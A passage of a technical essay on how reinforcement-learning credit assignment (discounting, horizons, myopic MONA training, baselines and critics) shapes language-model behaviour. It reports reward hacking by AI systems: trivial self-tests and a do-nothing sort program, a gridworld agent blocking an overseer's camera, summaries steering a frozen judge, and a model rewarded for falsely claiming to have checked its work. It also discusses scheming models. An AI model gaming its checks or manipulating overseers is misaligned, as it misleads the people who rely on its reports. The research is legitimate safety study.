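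Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran something close to a devaluation test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before each move. The model always picked up the key when a locked door blocked the way through a maze, but did so in only 17 per cent of runs when the researchers removed the door without retraining the model. In mazes with two equally short paths, however, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games.

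The drop from 100 to 17 per cent is consistent with the model mostly fetching the key to open the door, but a rule to fetch a key whenever there is a door would produce the same drop, because removing the door also changes what the model sees. The experiment also tests the model together with its written reasoning, so it doesn't show what any one token's computation contributes.

### Why varied tasks favour forecasts

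The reply to Turner's argument is that fixed responses work well only when situations repeat. Suppose the puzzles had ten possible endings and each prompt stated which of them counted. A model relying on memorised responses would need 1,024 for each kind of puzzle, one for every combination of endings that could count. A model that stored the chance of each ending after A and after B would need only twenty numbers per kind of puzzle. It could add up the chances of the endings that count and choose whichever of A or B had the larger total. If a model trained on a few hundred combinations chose well on the rest, memorised responses would be a poor explanation.

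An early experiment supports the reply. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a network with memory on a "two-step task", using an algorithm that had no model of the environment. Each option for the first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and the chance of reward at each place changes over time. If a reward follows an unusual transition, an agent that repeats successful actions will make the same first choice again. An agent that takes into account where each option usually leads will switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the place where it got the reward. The trained network behaved like the second agent.

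*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains how this can happen. Slow training across many related tasks sets the network's parameters, and the network's changing activity then works as a second, faster learning procedure. But the behaviour doesn't settle whether the network forecasts outcomes, because the rule "repeat after a reward and a usual transition, switch after a reward and an unusual one" gives the same choices without any forecast. A network with memory can use its whole history as a cue, which makes habits much harder to rule out.

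### What competence at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of the reply. They consider agents that receive a goal and choose actions to meet it. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to a charger, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

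Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that anyone who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.73 at depth 2, which is too loose to be useful, but it falls to 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that fails often can still yield accurate probability estimates if it can pursue long enough goals. Richens and colleagues call a set of such estimates a world model.

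The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose action B leads to success with probability 0.6, and the agent must return to the same state and take B ten times. It can meet its goal by getting either at most r successes or more than r. A perfect agent pursues whichever is more likely, and its actions reveal which one it chose. With r = 5, it bets on more than five successes, which has a 63 per cent chance. With r = 6, it bets on at most six, which has a 62 per cent chance. An observer who sees the bet switch between r = 5 and r = 6 can infer that the probability of success lies between about 0.55 and 0.64. This range is narrower with more repetitions and wider if the agent is imperfect.

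Agents that pursue only immediate results are exempt. If a goal must be met right after the first action, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve it. It can know that B is better than A without knowing whether their success rates are 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that can't put useful limits on the probabilities. The exemption covers the colour example because the outcome follows directly from a single choice.

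The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must always act the same way given the same history and goal. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error from agents that failed completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result and requires agents to handle only a narrower set of goals.

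The theorem's main limitation as evidence about outcome rewards is that it assumes the agent is already competent. Telling the model that gold is worthless amounts to giving it a new goal, and an agent that meets the bound for that goal will adjust its choice. The theorem therefore assumes the kind of flexibility that a devaluation test looks for, and it does not show that rewarding final answers produces it.

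Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they say explicitly that they do not prove the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could work out the probabilities from the table, but looking up an action in it involves no forecasting. When the tasks are varied enough, no network has room for such a table, so it is reasonable to expect the network to compute some consequences instead. That conclusion comes from limited capacity, which is not part of the theorem.

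### One forward pass or the whole chain

The theorem fits actions in an outside environment much better than tokens in a text. If the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each token makes the text longer, so no state recurs and the theorem's requirement that every state be reachable from every other fails. The transitions are also trivial, since writing "2" adds "2" to the text. To choose a good first line of a proof, a model mainly has to forecast what it will write later, but the theorem is about the environment rather than the agent's own future behaviour.

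When a model reasons in writing before pressing a button in a browser, the theorem treats everything from seeing the page to pressing the button as part of the policy. The world model it guarantees could therefore be spread across hundreds of forward passes (single runs of the network, each producing one token) and the text that links them. Some passes might produce the statement that A leads to gold, others the statement that gold is worthless, and later passes, with both statements as input, might produce the choice of B. The choice would then depend on the outcome, although each token could come from a habit of reasoning, such as listing the options and their results before deciding.

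The theorem would apply to a single forward pass if the model had to answer immediately and still met the competence requirement. Using Richens and colleagues' method, an experimenter could estimate the environment's probabilities from the model's immediate choices and again from its choices after written reasoning, then compare the errors. Far smaller errors after reasoning would suggest that much of the forecasting happens in the written text.

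Arghal and colleagues trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its hidden states, and scored how many moves it got right in order from the start. Guessing would get the first move right 25 per cent of the time and the first five about 0.1 per cent. From the states just before the written reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five 7.3 per cent. From the states after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time, but the earlier states still gave better predictions for sequences of five or more moves. The hidden states therefore contain some information about later moves before the model writes anything. It is unclear whether the model uses that information to choose its moves, because altering those states at a single layer did not change what it did.

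## How discounting and episode length limit the reach of reward

A policy gradient can select a step for its effect on a later reward only if that reward counts towards the step's credit. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, and rewards after the end of the episode don't count at all.

A reward that arrives k steps after a given step adds γᵏ times its value to that step's return. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but the weights shrink gradually. A reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away for 0.7 per cent.

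### When discounting changes a choice

In the A/B example, success follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.6. If the reward for success arrives k steps after the choice, the expected discounted reward is 0.1γᵏ for A and 0.6γᵏ for B, so B is six times as good as A at any γ above zero. Discounting only shrinks the average push on A's logit, from −0.08 to −0.08γᵏ, which is about −0.0005 at γ = 0.99 and k = 500. This push is still in the right direction, but sampling noise or stronger pushes from other steps on the same parameters can outweigh it.

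Now suppose that A also earns 0.3 immediately. Its value becomes 0.3 + 0.1γᵏ, while B's stays at 0.6γᵏ. At γ = 0.99:

| Delay before the outcome | Value of A | Value of B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.390 | 0.543 | B |
| 50 steps | 0.361 | 0.363 | B |
| 51 steps | 0.360 | 0.359 | A |
| 100 steps | 0.337 | 0.220 | A |

Training favours B only while γᵏ exceeds 0.6. When the delay is longer than 50 steps, training favours A, even though B earns 0.6 on average over the whole episode and A earns 0.4. For training to favour B at a delay of 1,000 steps, a designer would need a γ of about 0.9995.

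Even when the only reward comes at the end, discounting can also change which option training favours if the options take different amounts of time. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. One opening leads to a right answer 60 per cent of the time and takes 200 tokens, while another leads to a right answer 50 per cent of the time and takes 100 tokens. Without discounting, the first is better. At γ = 0.99, the first is worth 0.08 and the second 0.18, so training favours the second. If wrong answers earn −1 instead of 0, discounting also favours long wrong answers over short ones, because delay shrinks the penalty.

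### Discounting in language model training

Language model training nearly always sets γ to 1, and according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, developers rarely explore other values. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, which is unnecessary here because a response always ends. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason for leaving out discounting, which is to avoid penalising long answers relative to short ones. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a γ below 1 would suppress the reward for a correct final answer, which is the signal this training is meant to use.

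One exception is *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), which trained Gemma 2 with γ = 0.98, an effective horizon of only 50 tokens. The model scored 88.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 87.1 per cent at γ = 1. This shows that training can work when the early tokens of a long answer get very little credit, though a one-point difference is weak evidence about which value is better.

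Other researchers use discounting to shorten answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that reasoning models may need discounting, noting that one wrote up to 13 solutions before its final answer, even to trivial problems. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried several values of γ on a small Qwen3 model and found that smaller ones reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy.

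Discounting can change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found that lowering γ on the reward for correctness made a model quickly abandon approaches that did not work immediately. A low γ gives substantial credit only to the tokens shortly before the answer, so the early steps of a long solution get almost none. This is some of the best evidence that the reach of a reward affects how far the written reasoning looks ahead.

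A smaller γ can also make early steps more purposeful. *GEM* (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. When the reward was discounted more per turn, the model learned to finish in fewer turns, approaching the number needed by binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range. With γ = 1 and enough turns to find the number either way, a first guess of 1 earns as much as a first guess of 25. With a smaller γ, 25 is the better first guess because it tends to shorten the game, so the reward is discounted less.

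When γ is 1, only the end of the episode limits the reach of reward, and that limit is also a design choice. Yeo and colleagues rewarded two models with 1 for each correct answer and let them write up to about 16,000 tokens. The answers grew until many hit the limit, and accuracy then fell. Answers cut off by the limit earn nothing, so the limit eventually pushed the models towards shorter answers, even without an explicit penalty. In another comparison with a fixed number of training samples, a limit of 8,000 tokens gave better results than 4,000 or 16,000. A longer episode lets reward reach further, but the model may need more training to use the extra length.

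### The factor that practical algorithms leave out

Outside language models, discounting is common, but most algorithms do not follow the discounted theory exactly. The theory's objective is the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, with t counted from zero at the start of the episode. Its gradient is

∇J_γ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Discounting enters this formula in two places. Inside Q_γ, it shrinks each reward more the longer the delay between the step and the reward. The outer γᵗ shrinks a step's whole update more the later the step comes in the episode. Practical algorithms usually keep the inner discount and drop the outer one. In *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Thomas (2014) showed that this omission biased several popular methods, and argued that the bias made them better suited to maximising average reward than discounted reward.

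Suppose the only reward, R, arrives at the final step T. The exact formula gives step t a credit of γᵗ × γᵀ⁻ᵗR = γᵀR, which is the same for every step. The practical rule omits the factor γᵗ and gives step t a credit of γᵀ⁻ᵗR, which is smaller for earlier steps. At γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the exact formula credits every step with 0.37R, whereas the practical rule credits the last step with R and the first with 0.37R. Credit fades towards the start of the episode because the practical rule omits γᵗ. The exact discounted gradient would make long episodes count for less without neglecting their early steps.

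Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the update used in practice need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no single quantity that it increases. In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row and earns a reward of 1 only if both are right. The practical update multiplies the first choice's term by γ and leaves the second's unchanged. If the update were the gradient of a function, changing the second choice's parameter would have to affect the first term exactly as much as changing the first choice's parameter affects the second term. Here the two effects differ by a factor of γ.

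Another of their examples shows how badly this can go when one parameter controls several choices. The agent chooses left or right twice, and a single parameter sets the probability of going left both times. The rewards for always going the same way are:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always right | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

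At γ = 0, the update for each choice depends only on the reward that immediately follows it. The update for the first choice pushes the parameter towards left, but the update for the second pushes it towards right twice as strongly. Training therefore ends with the agent always going right, which gives the worst possible total reward and the worst possible first reward. Nota and Thomas point out that similar cases exist for γ = 0.99 and higher if episodes are long enough, and that neural networks routinely share parameters between situations.

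*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the bias from omitting the discount factor has an upper limit proportional to 1 − γ, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the updates with and without the factor are identical. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that restoring the factor can make the update perform worse. Nota and Thomas found that all eight algorithms in a popular software library omitted the factor, and that only one of the eight original papers acknowledged it. Why these methods still work well in practice is an open question.

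### A transformer trained with γ = 0

Setting γ = 0 does not make a transformer entirely short-sighted, even though each token then gets credit only for the reward that arrives with it. The support for this claim, given below, is a derivation from the update rule, not an experimental result.

Suppose the model writes "3 + 2 − 1 = 4" and a reward of R arrives with the final "4". At γ = 0 all the earlier tokens have a return of zero, so the whole update is R ∇ log π(a_T | s_T), where a_T is the "4". Now give each position i its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ, as in the analysis of pre-caching described earlier. The update becomes

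R Σᵢ ∂ log π(a_T | s_T) / ∂θᵢ

with the sum running over every position the network read before writing "4". The model predicts "4" by attending to hidden states at those positions, so the terms for earlier positions are generally not zero. The term for the third position changes how the network processes "2" in whatever way makes "4" more likely.

The reward does not, however, give any credit to the choice of "2". The update may still change the probability of writing "2", because all positions share one set of parameters, but that change does not depend on whether "2" helps. In janus's terms, training at γ = 0 is like likelihood training: consequence-blind from one token to the next, but not prediction-myopic. The reward for a later token can shape earlier computation through hidden states, but not through the choice of which token to write.

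To block the second route, a developer would also have to treat the earlier hidden states as fixed during the update. Starting each step from a fresh prompt has a similar effect between steps. The network computes new hidden states for the text it has already written, so the gradient from a later step does not flow back through the computation that produced an earlier one. The steps still share parameters, so an update to those parameters affects every step.

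### The same rewards with a shorter reach

MONA uses γ = 0 between steps and adds an overseer's approval, which in theory removes the incentive to set up later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, so the two differed only in how far back they assigned credit.

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem and writes ten test cases. A frozen copy of the model scores whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. Gemini then writes a program. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. The score for test-writing counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.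 They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs, but the ordinary version's tests had started to cover fewer cases. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of each word in a text. The ordinary version tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA version also tried whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary version was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its only test was the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned its input unchanged, while the MONA version's program called Python's sorting function.

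Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the reward it was trained on than MONA did, but it did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training reinforced writing easy tests because they raised the later reward for the program, whereas under MONA that reward could not affect how the model wrote tests. The model tried writing easy tests under both methods, so MONA did not avoid them merely by failing to find them.

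This is good evidence for the first of the three claims, that training selects a step for its effect on a later reward credited to that step. It is much weaker evidence for the third, because a model could learn to write trivial tests without representing the program it will write or the reward that will follow. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

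Farquhar and colleagues varied the reach of reward one step at a time in a four-by-four gridworld. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. Each episode lasts at most 50 moves and ends early if a camera detects a box entering the hole. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both.

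The researchers used value iteration, which computes the value of every state through repeated updates. Each update carries reward back one more step, so M updates give a horizon of M steps. They based the approval on the value of each state under a policy that does what the designers want, and added random noise to imitate a less accurate overseer.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, but with long horizons it learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise it did the task without cheating over a range of horizons. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, cheating appeared only at longer horizons.

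The pattern held for a neural network trained by policy gradients. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned this behaviour in about as many steps as a new network took to learn the intended one. A method that prevented cheating only by steering the agent away from trying it would not have helped here, because the network was already cheating.

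Unlike a discount factor, a fixed horizon completely ignores rewards beyond M steps and need not shrink the earlier ones. Lengthening the horizon can even reduce total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent looking one step ahead takes a path worth 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead takes one worth −91. The better path's first move looks good over one step and over the whole episode, but not over two steps.

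A loan-application experiment also shows that the approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In this task, a model could carry forbidden information about an applicant from its summary into a later decision. The researchers had a frozen model complete each episode from the summary, and used the result as the approval for the summary. Training still credited each step only with its own reward, but multi-step cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model. An overseer who played out every episode and calculated approval from the final reward would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Setting γ to 0 therefore shortens the reach of reward only if the immediate reward does not already depend on the later outcome.

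### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo had made a broader version of this point in a 2020 critique of myopic training, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking step a in state s. Then M is also the best achievable long-run return for an agent with the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. Adding γ times the best return from s′ to this reward gives back M(s, a). So for every myopic training setup there is a long-horizon setup with the same best behaviour.

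In the A/B example, suppose an overseer approves each token by its chance of success, giving 0.1 to A and 0.6 to B. A model trained only on this immediate approval learns to write B, as it would with an outcome reward. If the chances depend on the prompt in a complicated way, the model has to predict the approval, and the natural way to do that is to predict what will follow. Myopic training can therefore produce computation that looks far ahead. Supporters of myopic training largely accept this, but they disagree with Ngo about whether it makes training safer and what its drawbacks are.

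Ngo objects to myopic training because outcomes are usually easier to judge after the fact. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the agent then, and the algorithm will pass credit back to the email. A myopic overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Similarly, a Go program can learn just from who won, whereas an overseer would have to know the value of each move. Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this. They say that MONA, their myopic training method, would find it difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled experts until after the game in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. But they also prove that if the approval equals an expert's expected future return after each action, perfect optimisation gives a policy at least as good as the expert's, so myopic training can do better than imitation.

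The safety objection also starts from the overseer's need for foresight. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, it may influence the overseer, who then approves the first paragraph and reinforces the plan. Ngo argues that a prediction too vague to include the propaganda will probably also be too vague to train an agent for complicated projects such as building a rocket.

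Defenders reply that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward, because approval reinforces only steps that seem sensible to the overseer, while a faulty reward reinforces anything that exploits the fault. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. An overseer judging each action would not have approved of the circling, even though it raised the score. Ngo answers that an overseer who can recognise a bad step could equally well penalise it through an ordinary reward.

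The test-writing experiment supports the defenders on this last point. The model given ordinary training received the same scores for test-writing but still learned to exploit the tests, because the later reward outweighed those scores. The loan-application result supports Ngo's warning that approval can reintroduce long-range incentives. Neither result shows whether approval can stay independent of outcomes and still be good enough to train highly capable agents. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

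### Where an episode really ends

A developer can also give a system a short horizon and then lengthen it unintentionally. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current choice and on the one it made in the previous round:

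| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. An agent trained at γ = 0 should ignore the next round and defect. With a plain policy gradient, this nearly always happened.

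Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Every learner still trained at γ = 0, with the same rewards as before. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often learned to cooperate.

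Cooperation appeared partly because the outer loop compares learners after several rounds, when the cooperators have already benefited from their earlier choices. But it also appeared when the outer loop compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to have a higher reward. The outer loop selects for cooperation because of this correlation.

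Separate experiments tested the two explanations. In one, the outer loop was a policy gradient that maximised reward summed over an interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. The experiment on the correlation used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its estimate of the value of cooperating came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. So reward can favour far-sighted behaviour even when no part of the training process formally optimises reward beyond one round.

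One remedy is to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from each cooperative act. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, although it stayed as high as 20 per cent with small populations and very short intervals. The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where the recommender's choices changed users' interests and how often they came back. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users change faster and their interests change more overall.

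The same thing could happen with a language model if a company rewarded several versions of a chatbot only for what happened within each conversation, then kept the version whose users returned most often.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit designers have in mind, such as one conversation or one round of a game. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training puts pressure on the model to get reward. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the intuitive episode was one round, but the outer loop extended the incentivized episode to several rounds.

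A model may also come to care about what happens after the incentivized episode. Training does not directly reward such a goal, but it does not necessarily remove it if a model with that goal behaves equally well during the episode. Carlsmith considers such goals more likely if developers train models to pursue long-term aims, which they could do with long episodes or with short episodes designed to encourage long-term optimisation. For example, an overseer who rewards a model today for a good ten-year business plan is using a very short episode to train it to think ten years ahead.

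## What baselines and learned critics change

Discounting and episode length determine which rewards count towards a step's credit. Most algorithms then subtract a baseline from the total of those rewards, and some also replace part of the total with a critic's prediction. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, but using a critic's prediction can, because the step then gets credit for a predicted outcome as well as the real one.

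### Subtracting a baseline

Let b be a baseline that may depend on the state s but not on the step the model takes there. It contributes b Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) to the expected gradient. The sum is zero by the same identity that removed past rewards from the policy gradient, so even a badly chosen baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

In the A/B example, where success follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.6, the average return is 0.2. If we use that as the baseline, a success gets a credit of +0.8 and a failure −0.2. The average credit is then 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.1 for A, and 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.4 for B. The baseline leaves the average push on A's logit at −0.08 but reduces the variance of the push from a single episode from 0.074 to 0.048, so training needs fewer episodes to find the right direction.

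The baseline must not depend on the chosen step. If a developer subtracted the average reward for each step, 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B, the average credit would be zero for both and the model would learn nothing. A critic can cause a similar problem if it trains on a batch of episodes before the policy does, because it may fit those episodes so closely that no credit is left to train the policy. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy first.

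GRPO departs slightly from this rule because its baseline, the average score of a group of answers, includes the answer receiving the credit. With G answers, this multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

### Credit as a change in the expected outcome

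The most common target for a critic is V(s), the policy's average return from the current state. Subtracting it from Q(s, a), the expected return after a particular step, gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is −0.1 for token A and +0.4 for token B. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage as credit gives almost the lowest possible variance.

When a model writes text and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is its chance of finishing correctly. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so the advantage of a token is V after it minus V before it, or how far the token moved the chance of success. Over a response of T tokens, these changes add up to

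(V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + (V(s₃) − V(s₂)) + … + (R − V(s_T)) = R − V(s₁)

The right-hand side is the final surprise, the actual result minus the result expected at the start.

The advantages no longer account for the whole surprise when the environment is itself random. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits the return into the starting value, the effects of the agent's actions, and the effects of the environment's random moves, called luck. If the model writes A and succeeds, the surprise of 0.8 is the sum of −0.1 from choosing A and +0.9 from luck. In ordinary text generation the model samples every token itself, so there is no luck in this sense. If the model had written "success" itself, that word would have had an advantage of +0.9.

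Suppose a model writes the wrong answer "3 + 2 + 1 = 6", and its chance of a right answer was 0.5 until it wrote the second plus sign and zero from then on. The second plus sign has an advantage of −0.5, and the other six tokens have zero advantage. Uniform credit, as in GRPO, would give all seven tokens about −0.5, before scaling.

Giving every token the same credit is still correct on average. Each token receives the total surprise, which is the sum of all the tokens' advantages. The advantages of earlier tokens don't depend on the current choice, so they act as a baseline and cancel on average. The advantages of later tokens average zero because an advantage measures a step against the policy's own average. This leaves only the token's own advantage on average, but in a single answer, noise from every other step that mattered obscures it.

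### Denser rewards with the same best policy

A developer can also put the forecast into the reward itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this practice, called reward shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and added to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

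At γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel when the additions are summed over an episode, as they did with the advantages. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₁), which is the same for every policy. The additions therefore give the model a signal at every step without changing which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any other kind of reward may change which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves. In the classic failure, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. If the bonus had been based on a potential, riding away from the goal would have lost the agent as much reward as it had gained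 by riding towards it.

In the A/B example, the natural potential is the chance of success: 0.2 at the start, 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. Writing A then earns −0.1 immediately and writing B earns +0.4, which are their advantages. But the theorem also covers a potential that is badly wrong. Suppose it is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B:

| Token | Immediate addition | Average reward at the end, after shaping | Total |
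|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 | +0.4 |

The totals are correct because any reward the potential wrongly added is subtracted at the end of the episode. A learner that counted only the immediate addition would choose A.

Schulman and colleagues interpret a critic as a potential of this kind. If the critic is exact, a step's whole effect on later rewards appears immediately as a change in the critic's estimate. When the critic is inexact, part of that effect appears only at later steps, and the algorithm needs a rule for how much weight to give it.

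### How λ divides credit between the reward and the critic

In generalised advantage estimation, that decision is a number λ between 0 and 1. Let δₜ be the reward at step t plus the critic's next estimate (times γ), minus its current one. The credit for step t is

δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the advantage estimate is the actual return minus the critic's estimate at step t. The critic serves only as a baseline, so the update is correct on average even when the critic is wrong. At λ = 0, only δₜ remains, and every step except the last gets its credit entirely from the critic. Lowering λ reduces noise, but any value below 1 introduces bias when the critic is wrong.

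With γ = 1, an outcome reward R and k tokens still to come after step t, the sum can be rearranged as

λᵏR + (1 − λ)(V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λᵏ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₖ)) − V(sₜ)

where V now stands for the critic's estimates. The weights on R and the later estimates add up to one. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, R has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 per cent, for a token 100 places before the end. The other 99.4 per cent comes from the critic, and nearly two thirds of the total from its estimates over the next 20 tokens. So λ can cut off the direct influence of the final reward even when developers avoid discounting by setting γ to 1.

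Suppose a critic makes the error in the last table, estimating 0.2 at the start, 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and repeats its estimate unchanged until the outcome arrives. The average credit is then:

| Setting | Credit for A | Credit for B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | −0.10 | +0.40 | B |
| λ = 0.95, outcome 1 step later | −0.06 | +0.38 | B |
| λ = 0.95, outcome 100 steps later | +0.70 | −0.10 | A |
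| λ = 0 | +0.70 | −0.10 | A |

This supports the view that learned critics make training short-sighted. At low λ, training reinforces whatever raises the critic's next few estimates. If the critic overrates answers that contain "I have checked this twice", the model will tend to write that phrase whether or not it has checked anything.

On the other reading, the estimate is a forecast of the outcome, so a step that raises an accurate estimate also raises the chance of success. Credit is computed locally but still depends on how the episode ends, much as MONA's approval does when the overseer derives it from simulated outcomes. I think this reading is right for a critic that developers keep training on real results. If failure follows A nine times in ten, training will lower the critic's estimate from 0.9 towards 0.1, and the credit for A will turn negative. Credit therefore tracks the outcome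 only as well as the critic predicts it, and the critic's predictions can be poor for a long time.

### When the critic fails on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve AIME math problems with long written reasoning. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that has a critic and limits the size of each update. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

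Yuan and colleagues traced the shrinking answers partly to how the critic was initialized. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers and tends to score unfinished text low. Used as a critic, the copy gives higher estimates as the text gets longer, whatever the text contains. Each rise counts as a positive advantage, and these advantages accumulate most on the earliest tokens. The researchers conclude that this bias towards early tokens made the answers shorter.

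The other cause was λ, which was set to 0.95 for the critic's training targets as well as for the policy's credit, so at early positions the critic was learning almost entirely from its own later estimates. The corrected method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on the results of answers from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins. It also sets λ to 1 for the critic throughout, while keeping a lower value for the policy. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, AIME accuracy was 5.6 per cent for ordinary PPO, 35.8 for GRPO and 41.9 for VC-PPO.

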